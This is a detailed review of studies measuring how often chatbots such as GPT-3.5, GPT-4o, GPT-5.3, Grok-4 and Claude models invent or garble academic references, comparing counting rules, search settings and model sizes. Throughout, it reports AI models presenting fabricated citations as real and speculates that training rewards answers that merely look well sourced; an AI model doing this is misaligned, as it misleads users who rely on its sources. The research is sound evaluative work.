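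Asking the post-trained models for at least two references raised the share of their answers with a fabricated reference from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%, so length alone does not explain the increase. In the first three base models, asking for references lowered the share from 9% to under 1%, though base models seldom gave references at all, and the share rose in a fourth base model that Naboulsi added later. The 74% figure depends on a correction to the checking procedure. Without the correction it was 57%, which is still a large rise.

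These results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced, but they do not prove it. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most for obscure works, but it did not. Most of the increase also appeared after the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers, and before any stage that rewards one answer over another. Naboulsi concedes that the models may simply have been following instructions. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* somewhat supports that explanation, since ten models produced no formal references in 3,030 answers when the prompt did not request any.

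Inviting a model to abstain did help. When Naboulsi wrote in the prompt that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, the share of answers with any reference fell from 68% to 32%.

### Whether models recall well-known papers better

If models fabricate references because the real ones appear too rarely in their training data, they should reproduce references to frequently cited papers more accurately, since each citation repeats the reference. Niimi tested this by asking GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 19 were entirely fabricated. The other 81 matched the real references more closely as the logarithm of the citation count rose (r = 0.75, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). For papers with more than about 1,000 citations, GPT-4.1 reproduced the references almost word for word.

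The correlation shows that GPT-4.1 garbled obscure papers more than famous ones. It is weak evidence about outright fabrication, because a paper that does not exist has no citation count. Niimi also split all 100 references into halves by citation count and found lower accuracy in the less cited half, but the fabricated references presumably fell into that half automatically.

Smith and colleagues ran a much larger test. They asked each of their 38 models for ten references per topic, and the topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million papers, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. They scored 8,913 references for accuracy and relevance. In 37 of the 38 models, scores tended to be higher for topics with more papers. For 16 models of known size, they fitted this formula:

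quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of papers on the topic, and σ (sigma) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. According to the formula, a model ten times larger could do equally well on a topic with less than a thousandth as many papers. Model size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in scores, and size explains more of it than topic does.

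Larger models also recalled papers that were less famous. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. But even the largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored only 0.43 on rural school dropout, compared with 0.90 on climate change.

Smith and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so the number of papers on a topic is only a stand-in for how often a model saw it. Topics with few papers are also harder because a request for ten references has few right answers when the subject has only 32 papers. Smith has a conflict of interest as a co-founder of SourceVerify, the service that checked the references. The other authors evaluated the service against human judgements and found that it never accepted a fabricated reference as real.

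Rao and Callison-Burch named the paper they wanted, which avoided the shortage of right answers. Even with web search, the three models they tested got 93% of the details right for highly cited papers and 82% for rarely cited ones. GPT-5 didn't search for 49 papers, 48 of them highly cited, and still got 85% of their details right. Familiarity clearly helps a model recall a paper's details. There is weaker evidence that unfamiliarity leads a model to invent a paper, because these studies mostly measure accuracy and don't count fabricated references separately.

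### Whether models can tell real references from invented ones

A model that could recognise references it had made up might be able to withhold them. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal (2023) asked models follow-up questions about references they had written. Models including GPT-4 often gave inconsistent author lists for fabricated references and correct ones for real references. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a similar contrast when models answer the same request repeatedly. Real references scored up to 0.58 for stability, while fabricated ones scored no more than 0.23.

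Asking a model directly whether a reference is valid works much less well. *GhostCite* describes a test with 50 valid and 50 invalid references. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, got 56 right but recognised only six of the valid ones. GPT-5 got 36 right, fewer than the 50 expected from random guessing.

Other researchers have used *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Probes are usually measured by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen wrong item above a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for each part of a reference and reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92. A probe trained on one part, such as the title, was almost useless on any other, such as the authors, so they found no sign of a general signal that marks invented content.

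Naboulsi found something similar in an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe trained on references separated fabricated from real ones with an AUC of 0.886. Another probe, trained on true and false general statements, scored 0.434 on the same task, no better than chance. Naboulsi declines to conclude that the model "knows" a reference is fake.

That caution is justified because a probe may detect little more than a reader could see in the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a simple method using ten features of the visible answer matched or outperformed probes. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a classifier that used only the wording of each reference reached an AUC of 0.876, close to Naboulsi's result, although the models and references differed.

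Chen and colleagues also switched off 224 neurons associated with wrong titles in Qwen2.5-32B, and the share of correct titles rose from 76% to 83%. Switching off randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 60%. This suggests that the 224 neurons contribute to the errors, but the improvement is small and was measured on only about 100 references.

### What three disorders cannot show

GPT-4o's low fabrication rate for depression fits the familiarity explanation. But depression is better known to the public than the other two disorders and also has more famous papers and more possible right answers. Comparing the three disorders cannot separate the effects of these differences.

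The team also let GPT-4o choose which papers to include. On depression, it could fill much of a list with famous papers, so a low fabrication rate there doesn't show that it could recall an ordinary paper on the subject. To test that, researchers would need to name papers on each disorder with different citation counts and ask GPT-4o for their details. To test how the topic affects fabrication, they would need many more topics, including pairs with similar numbers of papers but different levels of public awareness.

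## The 2023 tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked GPT-3.5, the free ChatGPT model at the time, to write 42 short literature reviews. They found that 121 of the 222 references, or 55%, matched no real work. GPT-4, then available only to subscribers paying $20 a month, fabricated 18% of its references on the same topics.

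### Eighty-four student essays

Walters and Wilder ran their prompts in the first week of April 2023. They chose topics that American first-year students typically write about, such as the health effects of e-cigarettes, the purpose of Stonehenge and the impact of Brexit on the UK economy. Each prompt told the model to act as an academic researcher and write roughly 2,000 words with at least five scholarly sources. No review exceeded 1,400 words, even though the researchers typed "Please continue" whenever the model stopped early. GPT-3.5 gave an average of 5.3 references per review and fewer than five in 12 of its 42 reviews. GPT-4 averaged 9.9 and always gave at least five.

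The two researchers separated real references from fabricated ones in almost the same way the Deakin team later did, so of the 2023 tests, theirs is the most comparable to the Deakin study.

Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had at least one substantive error. Walters and Wilder do not report the share of all references that were either fabricated or had such an error, but it can be calculated from their counts. The table compares each model's share with the Deakin results.

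| | GPT-3.5 (2023) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4o (Deakin, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All references | 222 | 414 | 176 |
| Fabricated | 121 | 74 | 35 |
| Inaccurate | 43 | about 82 | 64 |
| Accurate | 58 | about 258 | 77 |
| Fabrication rate | 55% | 18% | 20% |
| Any-fault rate | 74% | 38% | 56% |

The share of references with any fault is well above GPT-4's for GPT-4o, but part of the gap could come from DOIs. The Deakin team counted a wrong DOI as an error, while Walters and Wilder treated links separately. The published Deakin totals don't show how many references had a wrong DOI and no other fault. However, 39 real references had a wrong volume number, so they would still be inaccurate if DOIs were ignored. Together with the fabricated references, that makes at least 74 of 176 faulty, or 42%, still above GPT-4's 38%.

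The 55% for GPT-3.5 is slightly above half. If the references were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 61%. Tech.co's wording would have been true of these 222 references, and probably of GPT-3.5's usual performance on such topics.

### Articles, books and chapters

GPT-3.5 fabricated 73% of its references to journal articles but only 23% of its references to books. Student essays on topics like purgatory or Stonehenge draw heavily on books, and books made up about a third of GPT-3.5's references. At Deakin, 94% of the references were to articles. With that mix and the same fabrication rate for each type, GPT-3.5 would have fabricated about 70% of its references instead of 55%.

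The same adjustment hardly affects GPT-4, which fabricated 18% of its articles and 8% of its books. It fabricated 70% of its book chapters, the same share as GPT-3.5, but its lists included only 23 chapters, so they had little effect on the total.

Later chatbots also made fewer errors with books. *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* (2025) reports that 78% of references to articles were fabricated, compared with 12.9% of references to books. Books may be easier because they have no volume, issue or page range to get wrong and because people mention well-known books in many places, but neither paper tests this.

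### Other counts from the same period

GPT-3.5's result was not unusual. Walters and Wilder collected six earlier studies of ChatGPT and calculated that 51% of their 732 references were fabricated. The rate was above half in four of the six studies. Rates ranged from 17%, for medical articles, to 94%, for geography, although the geography study had only 18 references.

Chen and Chen (2023), in *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles*, got an even worse result from GPT-3.5. They asked both models for journal articles while discussing health systems that learn from their own patient data. They judged 159 of GPT-3.5's 162 references (98%) and 53 of GPT-4's 257 (21%) to be fake. Some of their requests were very narrow, such as ten articles on predicting risk with one particular machine-learning method, and they noticed that narrower topics tended to produce more fakes. They checked everything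 from title to page numbers and counted any article that "failed this verification" as fake. They do not say whether a real article cited with the wrong page numbers would have failed.

### The search for shoulder trials

Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, set a harder task. A systematic review tries to find every study that meets stated criteria. The team gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard (Google's chatbot, later renamed Gemini) the criteria from 11 such reviews of treatments for the rotator cuff, the muscles and tendons around the shoulder joint. The paper came out in May 2024, but the team used versions of the models from July 2023.

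The paper gives a total of 471 references, but 109 of those came from the human-written reviews. The three models produced the other 362:

| Model | References | Counted as hallucinated | Rate | Also in the human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 139 | 55 | 39.6% | 13 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 34 | 28.6% | 16 |
| Bard | 104 | 95 | 91.3% | 0 |

The abstract gives Bard's rate as 91.4%. Bard often gave several versions of the same made-up reference. In one answer, four of the five titles began with the same words about tranexamic acid and bleeding.

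Real references were often useless for the task too. The prompts asked for randomised trials, but of the references accurate enough to count as real, only 39% of GPT-3.5's and 49% of GPT-4's were to randomised trials. The team tried each prompt with and without a minimum number of papers and kept the answer with more references. That choice may have raised the fabrication rates, if the models began inventing references after they ran out of papers they had learned well.

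### How the counting rule changes the rate

Chelli and colleagues counted a reference as hallucinated if any two of three details were wrong: the title, the first author and the year. This is not the same as asking whether the article exists. Take this deliberately altered version of Illingworth and Jack's 2018 paper on poetry:

> Illingworth, S., and Jack, K. (2019). Rhyme and reason: using poetry to reach underserved communities on climate change. *Climate Risk Management*. DOI 10.1016/j.crm.2018.01.001

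The authors, journal and DOI are correct. The year is wrong, and so is the second half of the title, which should be "using poetry to talk to underserved audiences about environmental change". A reader would find the right article within seconds. Researchers would nevertheless classify the reference differently:

| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deakin, and Walters and Wilder | Inaccurate | A real paper closely matches the title and authors |
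| Chelli and colleagues | Hallucinated | The title and the year are both wrong |
| Exact title search | Hallucinated | No page contains that title |
| Score from 0 to 11 | At least 4 points | Two for the title, one for the year, one for the missing web link |

Agrawal used an exact title search to label references from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models. A program searched for each title in quotation marks and labelled it as hallucinated if nothing came up. Four experts each checked 100 of the GPT-4 titles and agreed with the program on at least 99. The method is fast and works well for titles, but it would not flag a real title with invented authors.

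Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, devised the 11-point score. It also penalises a missing DOI and a paper that does not fit the topic, so an accurate reference to an irrelevant paper would get a point for "hallucination". GPT-3.5's median score was 11, the worst possible.

The Deakin totals show roughly how much Chelli's rule could change the rate. Among the 141 references to real publications in its six reviews, GPT-4o got 22 titles, 21 author lists and 33 years wrong. Those 76 errors mean that at most 38 of the references could have had two of these details wrong. If all 38 did, Chelli's rule would add them to the 35 fabricated references and the rate would be 41%. If none did, it would stay at 20%.

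Chelli's rule is lenient in other ways, because it ignores the journal, volume, pages and DOI. Among the references that passed, only 16% of GPT-3.5's DOIs and 20% of GPT-4's were correct. The Deakin rule would count every reference with a wrong DOI as inaccurate. If these are added to the hallucinated references, at least 89% of GPT-3.5's references and 85% of GPT-4's have at least one fault. GPT-4's figure is more than double the 38% from the student essays, where DOIs did not count.

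In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for 30 short medical papers and told it to include a PMID with each reference. Of the 115 references, 47% were fabricated and another 46% were inaccurate; only the remaining eight had no errors. The PMID was wrong in 93%. The researchers suggest that accuracy might have been better if they had not asked for PMIDs.

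The hallucination rate also depends on whether researchers count references that the model itself flags as possibly fictional. Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 20 influential papers on each of 25 psychology topics. In their main results, which count only references the model presented as real, 36% of GPT-3.5's references and 5.4% of GPT-4's were hallucinated. But GPT-4 had flagged many others as possibly fictional. Including flagged references raises its rate to 23.1%, while GPT-3.5's rises only to 39.1%. Both ways of counting are reasonable, because someone who reads the warning is not deceived but still has no usable reference.

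Researchers have not settled on one rule since. *AI in conjunctivitis research* counts fake and inaccurate references together as the "hallucination rate", which would be 56% for the Deakin reviews. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* uses the rule about two wrong details, while Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026), who tested three chatbots on the skin condition rosacea, keep inaccurate references separate, as the Deakin team did. It is easy to overlook these differences when quoting older results. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* gives a range of 18% to 39.6% for earlier versions. Those figures match GPT-4's rate in the student essays and GPT-3.5's in the search for shoulder trials, two tests that used different models, tasks and definitions.

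### Progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and then to GPT-4o

GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3.5. Four teams tested both models on the same topics, and GPT-4 had the lower rate each time, whatever rule the team used:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | 55% | 18% |
| Chen and Chen | 98% | 21% |
| Chelli and colleagues | 40% | 29% |
| Lehr and colleagues, excluding admitted fictions | 36% | 5% |

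The size of the improvement is much less certain. It ranges from about a quarter in the search for shoulder trials to more than four-fifths in the psychology test, but much of the improvement in the psychology test disappears if references the model labelled as fictional are counted as fabricated.

The Deakin study makes no such comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The fabrication rates were 18% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 19.9% for GPT-4o in 2025, but the tasks differed too much for these figures to show whether the models improved. Linardon reports "no clear evidence of reduced hallucination rates" while warning that topics, tasks and methods differ between studies. The rules for fabrication were nearly identical, but GPT-4 wrote about broad subjects and had to find five sources, while GPT-4o had narrower subjects and had to find 20. GPT-4o's lists were about three times as long. Models tend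 to list the papers they have learned best first, so a longer list should contain a higher share of fabricated references even if the model is equally good. GPT-4o could therefore have improved a good deal and still scored 19.9% on this harder task.

GPT-4o made more mistakes than GPT-4 in the details of real publications. It got the title wrong in 16% of them, compared with 3% for GPT-4, and the authors wrong in 15%, compared with 6%. Obscure topics could explain this, but GPT-4o could also be worse at recalling references.

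The gap of 2 percentage points between the two fabrication rates is too small to support a firm conclusion. By a rough calculation, its margin of error is about 13 points, assuming references within a review were as alike in the student essays as they were at Deakin. The true difference could therefore be large in either direction.

Better evidence comes from researchers who put the same questions to several models. Spennemann (2025), in *The Origins and Veracity of References ‘Cited’ by Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, followed up an earlier test of GPT-3.5 on archaeology. GPT-3.5 had invented a large share of its references. ScholarGPT, a version of ChatGPT meant for academic work, did better, and GPT-4o did better still. This is evidence of progress since GPT-3.5, but it does not show whether any of that progress came after GPT-4. Every genuine reference from the OpenAI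 models also appeared on Wikipedia, so some of their apparent skill may be memory of Wikipedia's reference lists.

*Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots* (Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompt and scoring scheme for several versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and repeated every question on three consecutive days. Newer versions generally gave more accurate references, though not always, and answers changed so much from day to day that the team would not confirm that ChatGPT had become more consistent. Both the Deakin team and Walters and Wilder took only one answer per prompt.

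## Newer models answering from memory in 2026

Models newer than GPT-4o still fabricate references when they answer from memory, some much more often than others. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi tested three chatbots on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injuries or diseases. GPT-5.3, then new in ChatGPT, fabricated 27 of its 100 references. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fabricated 8, and Grok-4, from the American company xAI, fabricated 50.

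With search switched off, each chatbot received ten prompts, one per topic, in separate sessions. Each prompt asked for exactly ten peer-reviewed papers from 2020 or later and told the chatbot not to fabricate anything. Two specialists checked the references without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

The prompts asked for ten references and no invented ones, which could conflict. A model that had learned only six suitable papers could not list ten without inventing four. All 30 lists had the full ten references. Seifi and Seyfi did not try the prompts without the warning, so their test cannot show whether it helped.

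### What the three models got wrong

The specialists scored each reference from 0 to 3. Each model wrote 100 references, so the counts below are also percentages.

| Score | Meaning | GPT-5.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accurate | 31 | 77 | 27 |
| 1 | Minor error, such as a typo or a wrong page number | 25 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | Wrong title, author, journal or year | 17 | 2 | 16 |
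| 3 | Fabricated | 27 | 8 | 50 |
| | **Any-fault rate** | 69% | 23% | 73% |

GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 produced faulty references at similar rates, but Grok-4's faults were more serious. About two-thirds of its faulty references were fabricated, compared with 39% of GPT-5.3's.

Both of GPT-5.3's rates are higher than the 20% and 56% that the Deakin team found for GPT-4o. That does not show that ChatGPT got worse, because this test covered a narrower specialty and accepted only papers from 2020 or later. GPT-5.3's results also varied widely by topic, with no fabricated references in two lists and seven in another. Treating each list as one observation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 44% for its fabrication rate, which includes GPT-4o's 20%.

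Seifi and Seyfi suggest that models fabricate less on topics with large clinical trials. The three models together fabricated two of 30 references on controlling blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, which several large trials have studied. They fabricated 15 of 30 on multimodal monitoring, which tracks several measures of the brain at once and has no large randomised trials.

This explanation fits the evidence that models recall well-known papers better, but the authors proposed it after seeing the results, and individual models often didn't follow the pattern. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated nothing on multimodal monitoring but invented two references on controlling body temperature, a topic with a trial of nearly 1,900 patients. On dangerously high pressure inside the skull, GPT-5.3 fabricated seven references, while all ten of Grok-4's were accurate. Each model produced only one list per topic,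 so much of this could be chance.

### Fabricated references and missing identifiers

GPT-4o supplied a DOI with almost every reference it fabricated in the Deakin test. GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 often left identifiers out, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely did. Across the three models, Seifi and Seyfi found no DOI or PMID in 46 of the 85 fabricated references (54%), compared with 56 of the 215 real ones (26%). They suggest a missing identifier may partly signal the model's uncertainty.

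Much of that gap comes from differences between the models. DeepSeek-V3 also fabricated few references, so it lowers the figure for real references and barely affects the other. The paper's percentages allow a comparison within each model:

| Model | Fabricated references without an identifier | Real references without an identifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 16 of 27 (59%) | 26 of 73 (36%) |
| Grok-4 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |
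| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 92 (7%) |

Grok-4's gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. GPT-5.3's is larger, but a missing identifier would still be a poor test for fabrication. A reader who rejected every reference without an identifier would discard 56 real ones, and 39 of the 198 left would be fabricated.

The paper also reports that three fabricated references had a correct identifier, which contradicts its rule that a correct identifier leads to a matching publication. The raters probably misclassified those three references or applied the rule loosely.

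### Larger tests that rely on software

Three larger tests queried models through APIs and used software to look up each reference in databases. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the engineer M. Z. Naser tested ten models on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. *GhostCite* covers 13 models and 40 fields of computer science. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked the models to supply it.

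| | Naser | *GhostCite*, search off | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 | 13 | 26 |
| Lowest rate | 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) | 14.7% (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 10.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Highest rate | 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 95.3% (Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B) | 98.4% (Mistral's Ministral 3B) |
| Overall | 41.7% | 52.7% | 55.4% |

*GhostCite* reports a headline range of 14.2% to 94.9%, which includes runs with search switched on. Its overall figure in the table is the average of the models' rates.

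These rates tend to be higher than the Deakin team's method would give, because the software relies heavily on the title. Both *GhostCite* and Topaz and colleagues required a match of about 90%. The altered reference to Illingworth and Jack's poetry paper, which has half its title wrong, would fail all three tests.

*GhostCite* also gave the models little room to stop early, because its prompts required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references at a time. The prompts included an example paper for each field, which sometimes backfired. Every reference that Grok-4-Fast wrote on artificial intelligence was invalid, and most combined pieces of the example papers.

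The average rate in *GhostCite* ranged from 29% for computation and language to 80% for digital libraries. Naser also found the lowest rate in language processing and artificial intelligence (27%), and the highest in structural engineering (50%). Naser attributes the difference to training data, because research on artificial intelligence is mostly free online while much structural engineering research is behind paywalls. This explanation is plausible, but neither test examined the training data.

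### Why Naser's rates are too high

Naser's software gave each reference a score for how well its title, authors and year matched a real publication. It labeled the best matches "confirmed" and the next group "probable". The main analysis counts everything except the confirmed matches as hallucinated.

To check this rule, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from each group. It found all 75 confirmed references, 71 of the probable ones and eight of those with no adequate match. Almost all the probable references were therefore real. Because the main analysis rejects them, its rates overstate fabrication, although Naser calls the rates conservative.

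Applying the shares from the sample to all 69,557 references gives a rough correction:

| Group | References | Share not found in the sample | Estimated fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 40,529 | 0 of 75 | 0 |
| Probable | 16,939 | 4 of 75 | about 900 |
| No adequate match | 12,089 | 67 of 75 | about 10,800 |
| All | 69,557 | | about 11,700 |

The corrected fabrication rate is about 17%, less than half the 41.7% in the main analysis. This figure is approximate because the samples were small and a language model did the checking.

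Naser reports that if probable matches count as real, the rates run from 9.3% for GPT-5-mini to 23.8% for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The worst model's rate is then about two and a half times the best model's, down from five times. Naser writes that the best three models are the same under either rule, but in the paper's table GPT-5-nano falls from second to fifth.

### References that the models did not have to remember

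Naser's rates have another problem, which involves the age of the papers requested. Models fabricated 74.1% of references when asked for recent advances and 55.0% when asked for the most important papers on a topic. Both exceed the overall rate of 41.7%, which is impossible if these two kinds of prompt produced all the references.

A likely explanation is that some prompts, according to the paper's appendix, included a list of papers from which the model had to pick the five most relevant. A model can copy those references from the prompt, so few of them should be fabricated. The 74.1% and 55.0% probably cover only the prompts that required recall, although the paper never states this.

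The overall rates therefore mix recall with copying, in proportions that may differ between models. If each topic appeared three times in both the "recent" and the "important" version, the response counts imply 606 recall prompts and 606 list prompts per model. Copying five papers from each list would produce 3,030 references. GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 in total, so it may have copied most of them, and its 11.4% rate may be a poor measure of its recall. For the same reason, the corrected 17% does not estimate how often models fabricate references from memory.

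The appendix also weakens Naser's claim that models give no references unless asked, because the prompts behind that result told the models not to cite anything. The models followed that instruction, so the result doesn't show what they would have done without it.

### Recent papers are harder

The gap between recent and important papers is more trustworthy than either rate, because the same software checked both. All ten models Naser tested did worse on recent papers, by 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and up to 24 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. A paper published shortly before a model's training ended has had little time to collect citations, and one published later cannot be in the training data.

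*GhostCite* found a similar pattern in the publication years that models wrote. The share of invalid references rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. Models may tend to put recent years on the papers they invent, which would raise the invalid share for those years even if real recent papers were no harder to recall.

The Deakin researchers asked GPT-4o to prefer papers from the last ten years, so it could cite work from 2015 onwards. Seifi and Seyfi excluded everything before 2020, which probably raised the fabrication rates of all three chatbots, making comparison with the Deakin test harder.

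### Whether newer models do better

Topaz and colleagues provide the best evidence on progress since GPT-4o, because they gave old and new models the same passages. They called a reference verifiable if its title matched a real paper and at least one identifier led to that paper. GPT-4o gave a verifiable reference in 47% of its responses, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026, did so in 76%.

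The improvement is larger when a verifiable reference must also have the correct journal, year and authors. GPT-5.5 gave such a reference in 48% of its responses. GPT-4o can have done so in at most about 14%, because only 30% of its verifiable references had the right authors.

The passages were unusual because in 50 of the 69, the published paper had cited a fabricated reference at that point, so there may have been no obvious paper to name. But the test accepted any real paper, whether or not it supported the passage. When the models fabricated references for these 50 passages, they almost never reproduced the published ones.

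Author lists were the least accurate detail. Among the verifiable references from all 26 models, 97% had the right journal and 96% the right year, but only 52% had the right authors. A typical faulty reference listed the real first author followed by invented co-authors. In the Deakin test, by contrast, author lists were among the most accurate details and DOIs were the least accurate. The results differ partly because a reference from the 26 models needed a working identifier to count as verifiable.

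A newer or larger model can also improve at one part of the task and not another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the later Claude Opus 4.6 both gave verifiable references in about 77% of their responses. Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 79% of those references, compared with 29% for Sonnet 4.5, a difference that a user who only clicked on the links would not notice.

Across the five models first released in 2026, 35% of responses contained a fabricated reference, compared with 55% across all 26 models. This suggests progress, but the full set includes several very small models, and the smallest model did worst in every family with more than one size. Newer models may also have an advantage because their training data includes later papers.

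Naser's comparisons are less encouraging. The fabrication rate fell from 45% for GPT-4o-mini to 11% for GPT-5-mini, but it rose from 49% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both changes are much smaller if probable matches are counted as real, with the rate falling from 17% to 9% for the OpenAI models and rising from 19% to 23% for the Anthropic ones. The lists in some prompts make even these figures hard to interpret.

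A model with a lower fabrication rate can still give users more fabricated references if it cites more sources. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a paper on research-level mathematics, compares models from 2025 and 2026 without internet access. The newer versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen cited far more sources. The number of fabricated references per response rose in all four pairs of models, even where the fabrication rate did not.

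The authors conjecture that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find. Without those tools, the models may keep writing references in the same style but invent the content. They do not test this idea, which resembles the theory that training rewards answers that look well sourced.

No published study appears to have tested GPT-6 or any later OpenAI model answering from memory. The newest OpenAI model in these studies is GPT-5.5, so the results are for older models than those ChatGPT has used since October 2026.

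### Models that decline to give a reference

Some fabrication rates look low partly because the model often gave no reference. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate in the test by Topaz and colleagues, with a fabricated reference in 10.2% of its responses, but it gave no reference in 52.1% of its responses. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated.

By that measure Opus 4.8 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seldom declined and fabricated about 13%. Opus 4.8 may still be safer for someone who would rather have no reference than a false one. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only other model that declined in more than 3% of its responses.

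Something similar happened in a test about rosacea, a chronic skin condition of the face. In December 2025, Uçar and colleagues put 20 patients' questions to the free versions of three chatbots with search off. After each answer, they asked for full details of the "specific external references used". The models had not looked anything up, so the accurate reply was that they had used none.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions. Its other six answers contained 43 references, and only one of the six included any fabricated references. ChatGPT-5.2 gave references for every question, 152 in total, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 103.

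The paper gives fabrication rates only as ranges across questions, from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Calculating an overall rate for either model would require the number of references for each question, and the ranges may leave out answers in which every reference was real. One person checked all the references, so there is no measure of how often a second checker would have disagreed.

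### Tests with search on but perhaps unused

Turning on web search does not guarantee that a model will use it. For *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, Kutluay and Kondil (2026) turned on web search in a paid ChatGPT account in March 2026. They asked how to treat open fractures, in which the broken bone is exposed through a wound, and then requested three PubMed references for each of the 15 topics in the answer.

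Of the 45 references, 11 were accurate, 19 were inaccurate and 15 were unverifiable. The unverifiable ones included books and guidelines as well as anything the two surgeons could not find, so at most 33% of the references were fabricated. If all 15 count as faulty, 76% of the references had some fault.

Eight of the 11 accurate references were the same review article, repeated under different topics. Counting each source once leaves only four accurate references out of 36. Asking for three references on every topic may have encouraged both the repetition and the errors.

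The output did not show whether ChatGPT had searched. Its results were close to the 27% and 69% that GPT-5.3 scored in neurocritical care with search off. Many of the PMIDs were also wrong, which should be rare if a model is copying them from PubMed. Both facts suggest that ChatGPT answered at least partly from memory, but a single conversation is not enough to be sure.

*GhostCite* has the same problem on a larger scale. It tested all 13 models with search and step-by-step reasoning switched off, then with both switched on. The average rate of invalid references rose slightly, from 52.7% to 54.8%. The rate changed by less than one percentage point for nine models, but rose from 42.5% to 59.0% for GPT-5.

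The results do not justify the authors' conclusion that fabrication reflects a basic limit in what the models know about the literature. The authors switched both features on together, so they cannot separate the effects. They also used settings on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and they acknowledge that these settings may not match each company's own search system. A model that had begun to look up papers should have changed by more than a point in either direction, so many of the models may not have searched at all.

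## ChatGPT and other systems with web search

A model with web search can cite a paper it never learned. It sends a query to a search service, which returns titles, web addresses and short extracts from pages. It may then open some of the pages or try another query. The system adds the retrieved text to the model's input along with the user's request, so the model may be able to copy the right DOI from it.

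However, the model does not have to copy references from search results. A search result may show an article's title and first author but not its page range, and the model may then supply the page numbers from memory or guess them. It may also answer without searching.

Rao and Callison-Burch gave three models the titles and first authors of 931 papers, asked for full references and recorded how often the models searched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 99.9% of the papers, Gemini 3 Flash for 97.6% and GPT-5 for 94.7%. GPT-5 retrieved a median of 50 sources per paper, compared with 10 for Claude and 8 for Gemini. But it got 46% of the references entirely right, compared with 53% for Claude and 54% for Gemini.

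Across the three models, 49% of the references had at least one fault, but many of the faults were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the details and invented 1.8%. The Deakin team ignored missing details, so it would have counted fewer of these references as inaccurate. Every request named a real paper, so the models had little opportunity to invent a whole one. Even so, 14 of the 2,793 references contained three or more details from a different paper.

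The companies' interfaces do not show whether a model copied a detail from a page or wrote it from memory after searching. A result obtained with "search on" may therefore come from a model that copied carefully, wrote from memory, or did not search.

### ChatGPT-5 and the orthopaedic guidelines

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, published in July 2026, tests ChatGPT roughly as a doctor might use it. Bernstein and five colleagues took 70 recommendations from guidelines by the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons and rewrote them as questions. The guidelines cover hip fractures, rotator cuff injuries, abnormal hip development in children and cancer in the thigh bone. In February and March 2026, five medical students each asked ChatGPT all 70 questions from their own paid accounts and requested supporting references.

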